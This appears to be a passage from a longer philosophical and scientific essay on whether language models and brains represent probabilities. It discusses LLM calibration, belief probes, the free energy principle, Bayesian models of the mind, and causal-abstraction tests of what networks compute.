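A language model's probability for the token "fog" is its estimate of how likely "fog" is to come next in the text, not how likely it is that there is fog. To get a probability about the world from the model, researchers may take the probability it gives to answering "yes" to a question, ask it to write down how confident it is, or train a probe on its internal activations.

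Consistency over sequences doesn't carry over to these readings. Suppose a model gives "yes" a probability of 0.7 after "Is the car speeding?" and 0.5 after "Is the car within the limit?" Both are legitimate probabilities of a token after a prompt. As probabilities about the car, they add up to 1.2. Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, tested the numbers that models state against identities such as

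P(A) + P(B) = P(A and B) + P(A or B)

The judgements often broke them, in ways that resembled systematic human errors.

Training after the initial next-token stage can also separate the readings. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gave a calibration error of 0.007 on a set of multiple-choice questions before this later training and 0.074 after it. The later training rewards answers that people prefer, and correct probabilities need not maximize that reward. Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Just Ask for Calibration*, found that several models trained this way were usually better calibrated when they stated their confidence in words than in their token probabilities.

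*Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (Levinstein and Herrmann, 2023) tested two probing methods for reading from a model's activity whether it treats a sentence as true. The probes failed to generalise in basic ways, for example from plain statements to their negations. All these results show that good calibration under one way of reading a model's probabilities doesn't guarantee calibration or coherence under another. They come from models released by 2024, and the gaps may be larger or smaller in current models.

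### Are these numbers credences?

A credence is a degree of belief. In *On the Attribution of Confidence to Large Language Models*, Keeling and Street (2024) argue that when scientists attribute credences to language models, we should usually take them literally, as making claims that could be true or false. They find it plausible that language models have credences, but consider the evidence inconclusive. They add that even if the models do have credences, current methods might not track them. This doubt is more pressing when a model's token probabilities and stated confidence disagree, because both can't be right about the same credence.

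Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, propose four requirements for an internal representation to count as belief-like. It should be accurate and coherent, it should work the same way across different subjects, and the model should use it. The last requirement is close to the use claim.

The belief states in small transformers do well on accuracy, and the editing experiments give some evidence that the networks use them. Coherence is less informative than it appears, because a linear probe fitted by least squares to targets that sum to one will produce outputs that also sum to one, even if the activity is random. A better test, which Ehrlich and colleagues began, is to edit one belief and check whether the network's other predictions change as probability theory requires.

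Uniformity is the least tested requirement, because each small transformer learned a single source of sequences and Balcells and colleagues fitted a separate probe to each sequence. A language model could track the state of every process in its prompt without having a common way to represent the probabilities that a car is speeding, that the weather is foggy and that a patient needs a cast.

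## Is there a fact about whether a system is probabilistic?

Suppose researchers recorded every unit of a network, edited its activity and tested it on dozens of new tasks. They could agree on every result and still disagree about whether the network represents probabilities, because they disagree about what would make that claim true. Some call anything that optimises an objective "probabilistic". Others think that the probabilities exist only in the researcher's model, or that they are internal states with particular effects, or that whether a system has them depends on how it would learn new tasks.

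### Everything that optimises

The neuroscientist Karl Friston's free energy principle builds a general theory of perception and action on the link between objectives and probabilities. Let q(z) be a system's current distribution over a hidden cause, such as a car's speed, and let p(x, z) be its generative model. The free energy is

F = average over q of [log q(z) − log p(x, z)] = KL(q ‖ p(z|x)) − log p(x)

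The last term, −log p(x), is the surprise, which is large when the model gave the reading x a low probability. A system can lower F by bringing q closer to the posterior, by acting so that its next reading is less surprising, or by adjusting its generative model. Supporters therefore see perception, action and learning as three ways of reducing F. They don't consider model indeterminacy a problem. If nearly every objective corresponds to a log-probability, they think this reveals something that optimising systems have in common.

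Familiar theories follow from the principle under three standard approximations, according to Friston, in *The Physics of 'As If'*. One of them, the Laplace approximation, treats q as a bell curve. For a clear-day reading of 30 mph on our road, the centre m of that curve then moves at a rate proportional to

(30 − m)/25 − (m − 20)/25

Each term is a prediction error divided by its variance. One error is the difference between the reading and the estimate, and the other is the difference between the estimate and the prior. The two terms balance at 25 mph, the posterior mean. This is a small example of predictive coding, the theory that neurons signal such errors to each other.

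A ring on a rail, tied by two equal springs to marks at 20 and 30, obeys the same equation if thick oil slows it so that its speed is proportional to the springs' net pull. It stops at 25. If we make the spring at 30 a quarter as stiff, the ring stops at 22, which matches the estimate in fog. We can call the ring's position an estimate and the springs' energy a surprise, but we can predict everything the ring does from the springs without using those terms.

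Lippl and colleagues make the same objection to Friston's view, citing the philosophers Nico Orlandi and Ned Block. They accept that the view is consistent and can help with modelling the brain, but argue that a non-probabilistic account could also explain everything the view predicts.

Friston can reply that the principle was never meant to make such predictions. *Information as Maximum-Caliber Deviation* (2026) reports that he has described it as a mathematical construct, for which falsifiability is not a clear goal. The testable theory is active inference, a specific account of how the brain perceives and acts, which researchers have recently tried to distinguish from its rivals. This is a fair defence of the principle, but it means that any evidence about a particular brain or network has to come from active inference.

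The approximations matter too. *Response to Karl Friston* discusses the argument that we have to idealise the brain to explain it with generative models, much as physicists simplify a cow to a sphere. For example, the mean-field approximation, another of Friston's three, treats hidden causes as independent. A pedestrian who glimpses a car crossing their view should think it is either near and slow or far and fast. Independent beliefs about distance and speed would also allow it to be near and fast.

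### Models as descriptions

We can calculate a planet's orbit without supposing that the planet solves equations, and we could treat Bayesian models of the mind the same way. Matteo Colombo and Peggy Seriès argued in 2012, as Mangalam recounts, that many of these models are mainly descriptive tools without identified counterparts in the brain. If so, behaviour that fits a Bayesian model is weak evidence that the brain itself is Bayesian. Colombo, Elkin and Hartmann (2018), in *Being Realist about Bayes, and the Predictive Processing Theory of Mind*, add that the Bayesian approach is not simpler, more unifying or more rational than its alternatives, so these virtues give us no special reason to think it is literally true.

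Another argument appeals to conscious experience. Block (2018), in *If perception is probabilistic, why does it not seem probabilistic?*, asks why we don't experience the full range of probabilities if perception represents them. Each neuron in MT, a visual area that processes motion, responds to a wide range of directions, yet a car in plain view seems to move in one direction, not in many directions to different degrees. But this is evidence only about what reaches consciousness. The brain could use a distribution to decide when to cross the road without our experiencing any of it.

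Mangalam complains that Bayesian researchers don't keep to the descriptive view. When they present supporting data, they say that neurons encode priors or prediction errors, but when the data don't fit, they say that the brain only behaves as if it were Bayesian, or they change the prior, call the inference suboptimal or move to another level of analysis. Mangalam calls the theory a metaphor that becomes a myth if nobody turns it into a mechanism, meaning specific parts whose organised activity produces the behaviour.

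Mangalam also lists findings that would count against the theory. Two are that neurons thought to signal prediction errors respond no differently when an expectation is violated, and that changing a person's uncertainty has no effect on how strongly neurons respond or how they are connected. These tests are useful because they could show that specific versions of the theory are wrong, but passing them would prove little. A brain that tracked only contrast would also respond differently when low contrast made a person uncertain, and Mangalam notes that simple adaptation can produce some of the responses attributed to prediction errors.

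The blog post *Beyond Bayes* (2026) replies that Bayesian and mechanistic models answer different questions. A Bayesian model can show why slowing down in fog is sensible without identifying the neurons responsible. Mangalam largely agrees, accepting Bayesian models as descriptions of tasks and summaries of behaviour. The reply doesn't support the claim that a particular population of neurons encodes a posterior, because that claim is about mechanism.

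### What changing a prior should do

Realists think some Bayesian models describe real psychological states. Rescorla (2018), in *An interventionist approach to psychological explanation*, holds that psychology explains an outcome by specifying how it would have differed if something had altered the relevant psychological states. The states in a Bayesian model include the prior, so on this view we should be able to use the model to predict what would happen if we changed only the prior. This standard differs from Mangalam's because we could know the effects of changing a state before we knew which neurons realised it.

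On our road, a reading of 30 mph should have these effects:

| Change to the system | Clear day: estimate and standard deviation | Fog: estimate and standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25 and 3.5 mph | 22 and 4.5 mph |
| Centre of the prior moves from 20 to 40 mph | 35 and 3.5 mph | 38 and 4.5 mph |
| Variance of the prior rises from 25 to 100 | 28 and 4.5 mph | 25 and 7.1 mph |

A system that stored only a usual speed and a separate weight for each kind of weather could imitate the second row with one change. To imitate the estimates in the third row, it would need to change both weights. In the third row, the probability that the car exceeds 30 mph on the clear day also rises from about 0.08 to 0.33, so the pedestrian from the first example should now wait instead of crossing. If altering one internal quantity had all these effects, calling that quantity the variance of the prior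 would explain a good deal.

Such a test could also limit how freely we can trade off beliefs against values when explaining a system's behavior. Changing the prior should affect every task that involves the speed of cars, while changing one payoff should affect only the decisions that involve that payoff. To imitate a new prior, we would have to change the payoffs in all those tasks in a coordinated way.

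Realists also need to say what a probability inside a system is. Thomas Icard proposed in 2016 that it is a propensity to produce samples from an internal generative model. On his account, if a network assigns a probability of 0.92 to a car speeding, its model tends to produce "speeding" in 92% of samples. The car that brakes on eight foggy mornings out of ten has a propensity to brake, but it has no generative model from which its braking is a sample. Icard's proposal therefore still requires us to identify the generative model.

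*Bayesian Models of the Mind* (Rescorla, 2025) claims that certain mental processes conform at least approximately to Bayesian norms. Allowing for errors makes the claim harder to refute unless we decide beforehand how large the errors can be. An experimenter who wants to change a prior must also decide which pattern of activity to change, because nothing in a network is labelled "prior".

### Is transfer evidence or a definition?

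We could also define probabilistic systems by what they are disposed to do. Perhaps having a posterior just is having certain abilities. Koblinger and colleagues describe two advantages of a posterior besides flexibility and combining cues. It can guide the search for information. For example, a pedestrian can look wherever the next glance should leave the least uncertainty. It also helps a system learn from cases where it never finds out the right answer, by letting it average over the adjustments that each possible answer would require.

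Lippl and colleagues call probabilistic transfer a test, but they also make it part of their definition of a probabilistic representation. Two of them, Morrison and Kriegeskorte, raised the same issue about algorithms in their relearning experiments. Morrison and colleagues cite Edward Tolman's 1948 finding that rats learned a route between two points in a maze faster if they had already wandered around the maze. Tolman concluded that these rats had already learned a map. We can treat their speed as evidence of a map in the brain, or we can define having a map as being able to learn routes quickly.

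If transfer is only evidence of which algorithm a network uses, it needs an independent check. Morrison and colleagues hope that better methods may one day provide one by finding internal parts that match the algorithms they attributed to networks. If transfer instead defines the algorithm, no check is needed, but a network's algorithm then depends on its learning rule, as their hand-built example showed.

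We could avoid this by attributing the disposition to the network and its learning rule together. Sugar is soluble in water but not in oil, and a hidden layer might likewise support correct transfer under one learning rule but not another. The claim is then a fact about the pair, and it tells an engineer which ways of training a new output will make proper use of the hidden layer's uncertainty. A realist will still want to know what about the layer makes this possible.

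### Strong and weak definitions

Two supporters and two sceptics of probabilistic perception tried to agree on a definition and failed. In *Is perception probabilistic?* (Rahnev, Block and colleagues, 2021), the supporters, Janneke Jehee and Rachel Denison, require that the likelihood or the posterior can be expressed as a function of a neural population's response, and that later brain areas can use that information when a task calls for it.

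They distinguish this from a heuristic that relies on a cue such as contrast. If a person looks at a grating for longer, their uncertainty about its orientation falls but its contrast stays the same, so a system that relied on contrast would not register the change in uncertainty. They think the strongest evidence comes from studies that decoded uncertainty from the visual cortex and found that it predicted behaviour.

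The sceptics, Dobromir Rahnev and Ned Block, reply that a definition has to specify whether the brain or the experimenter defines the distribution, whether the distribution has to satisfy the axioms of probability, and how much of perception it covers. Strong probabilistic perception means that the brain defines a true probability distribution over everything it can perceive. Weak probabilistic perception means that an experimenter can define a distribution for a particular task and behaviour depends on more than one summary of it, such as its mean and variance.

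They illustrate the weak version with a single-celled organism that has two sensors. One responds to a molecule from a food, and the other to a different molecule whose concentration happens to rise with the precision of the first sensor. The organism approaches whenever the two signals add up to more than some threshold. If the threshold is 10, it approaches with signals of 6 and 5 but not with 6 and 3. An experimenter can describe the organism as approaching only when it is sufficiently certain that the food is there, although it only adds two numbers.

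Rahnev and Block conclude that all the evidence so far concerns the weak version and lends almost no support to the strong one. They also doubt that the strong version is true. People can learn to recognise new kinds of object, such as mobile phones, so a brain with a distribution over everything it can perceive would need a way to add new possibilities to that distribution. They prefer the idea that perception produces a best guess and a measure of its uncertainty.

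The example shows that the weak definition is too easy to meet, but the strong one requires more than most researchers claim. A system could represent probabilities of car speeds without doing so for everything else it sees. Koblinger and colleagues similarly distinguish brains that represent uncertainty only about the variable a decision depends on from brains that represent it about many variables. Both kinds of brain would have posteriors and would differ only in how many.

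Rahnev and Block set intermediate definitions aside because they knew of nobody who held one. Lippl and colleagues have since proposed one. It requires source invariance and transfer, but doesn't require a brain to represent the axioms. The organism would not meet this definition, because it has only one behaviour and so no second task in which to use its uncertainty.

### Does the distribution have to be complicated?

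A bell curve is fully determined by its mean and variance, so a system that represented only bell curves would need only a best guess and a measure of uncertainty. Jehee and Denison therefore accept that supporters need to show that later brain areas can use more complicated distributions, such as lopsided ones or ones with several peaks. Rahnev had earlier asked for such evidence.

The experimental evidence so far is mixed. *Perception is rich and probabilistic* (Jabar and Fougnie, 2022) briefly showed people a complicated shape and asked them to place several bets on which shape it was. The bets were more spread out when people were less accurate, and their average became more precise as people placed more. People therefore knew more than a single best value. But the spread would also follow accuracy if people had only a best guess and a measure of its uncertainty, so that part of the result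 doesn't show that they had a more complicated distribution.

Lippl and colleagues reject complexity as a criterion because probability theory applies to simple distributions as well as complicated ones, and there is no obvious technical measure of how complicated a distribution is. They add that any continuous distribution of a single quantity is a transformed bell curve. For example, a pedestrian's beliefs about a car's speed might follow a bell curve. The same beliefs would form a lopsided curve when expressed as the time the car will take to cover a tenth of a mile, because travel time is distance divided by speed. It would be odd if these beliefs counted as probabilistic when measured in seconds but not in miles per hour.

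Rahnev and Block also separate the two issues in their joint paper. A system could keep several interpretations of an image available without assigning them probabilities, and it could represent a probability distribution by its mean and a few other summary statistics.

Complicated distributions can still make good tests. In the earlier task of reporting exp(x), a bell curve and a distribution split between two values had the same mean and variance but different correct answers. A system that gave both correct answers would have to use more than the mean and variance. If it failed, we could conclude that it represents only some features of distributions, but not that it represents no probabilities.

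### Can a rock compute a posterior?

Pan-probabilism resembles an older worry about computation. Hilary Putnam argued in 1988 that every ordinary physical system implements every finite automaton, an abstract machine that moves between a limited number of states. Suppose a machine goes through the states A, B, A, B in four seconds. In the same time, a rock warms slightly and passes through physical states 1, 2, 3 and 4. If we define A as "1 or 3" and B as "2 or 4", the rock has gone through the same sequence as the machine.

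David Chalmers replied in 1996 that this mapping describes only what actually happened. A program also determines what the machine would have done from a different starting state or with a different input, and the rock has to match that too. Chalmers also required the parts of a complex computational state to correspond to distinct parts of the physical system. A rock is very unlikely to meet these conditions for an interesting program.

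Researchers can test such conditions directly in artificial networks. In causal abstraction, they propose an algorithm and a map between its variables and the network's activity. They then replace one part of the activity with its value from another input and check whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts. For example, our speed network might estimate 25 mph from both a clear-day reading of 30 mph and a foggy reading of 45 mph. If we process the clear-day reading but replace only the part mapped to the posterior's variance with its foggy value, the network's decision about whether to cross should switch from crossing to waiting.

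However, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that tests of this kind are trivial if the map can be arbitrarily complicated. Any algorithm for a task can then be mapped to any network that performs it, under five assumptions:

- The possible inputs can be listed, even if the list is infinite.
- No two inputs produce the same activity in any layer.
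- In every layer, some pattern of activity leads to each possible output.
- The network has enough units, in a suitable order, to match the steps of the algorithm.
- The network performs the task correctly.

Roughly, the second assumption means that a map can identify the input from the activity and look up the value the algorithm would have at that point. The third means that, after a replacement, the map can be set to give a pattern of activity that produces the output the algorithm requires. So a network that had only memorised when to cross could, with a complicated enough map, pass every test of whether it computes a posterior first.

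This goes further than Putnam's argument because the tests cover what would happen under interventions. The tests also assign separate parts to separate variables, but the map can mix all the units in a layer before dividing them into parts. Chalmers's requirement of distinct physical parts is closer to the strictest version of the method, in which each variable has its own neurons.

Sutter and colleagues found that the problem arises in practice. They tested language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters on a task in which the model must work out which of two people received something. The two smallest models never learned the task. Yet with a complicated map, an algorithm for the task perfectly matched models of every size before training, when their weights were still random.

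### Which mappings should count?

One answer is to allow only simple maps. In the largest of these models, a linear map came close to a perfect match only after full training, and its success roughly followed the model's own performance. A complicated map matched almost perfectly at every stage. This makes the linear result look more informative, but Sutter and colleagues say they can't formally justify that intuition. Linear maps sometimes scored higher than the network's own accuracy, so they may perform part of the computation themselves. They could also miss features that networks encode non-linearly, and there is evidence that some features are encoded this way.

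It also helps to test a map on cases not used to fit it. Sutter and colleagues fitted a complicated map on sentences with one set of names, and it did badly on sentences with different names. The proof guarantees only that a perfect map exists, not that anyone could learn it from limited data or that it would work on new inputs. For the speed network, we could fit the map on clear and foggy days and test it at night, as in cross-decoding.

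Because of model indeterminacy, a claim about probability has to restrict the generative model as well as the map. We can either fix the model in advance or infer it from one task and keep it for the next. The map should also stay the same between tasks, because if it needs refitting for each new payoff, the map could be solving the tasks rather than the system.

*Author's Reply to Corey Maley* expresses doubt that a complete theory of what computation is is in sight, or that it would apply to the brain if we had one. We don't need such a theory to test whether one fixed, simple map predicts the effects of new edits on new tasks. Most maps will fail, so success would depend on the network, not just on how the researcher chose to describe it.

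Even if we allowed only linear maps, we could not tell whether the network reading the roadside sensor has beliefs about fog or about thick haze, because beliefs about one convert linearly into beliefs about the other. To decide between them, we would need to connect the network's activity to something besides the sensor's readings, such as a direct measurement of the fog or an action that is useful only when there is fog.
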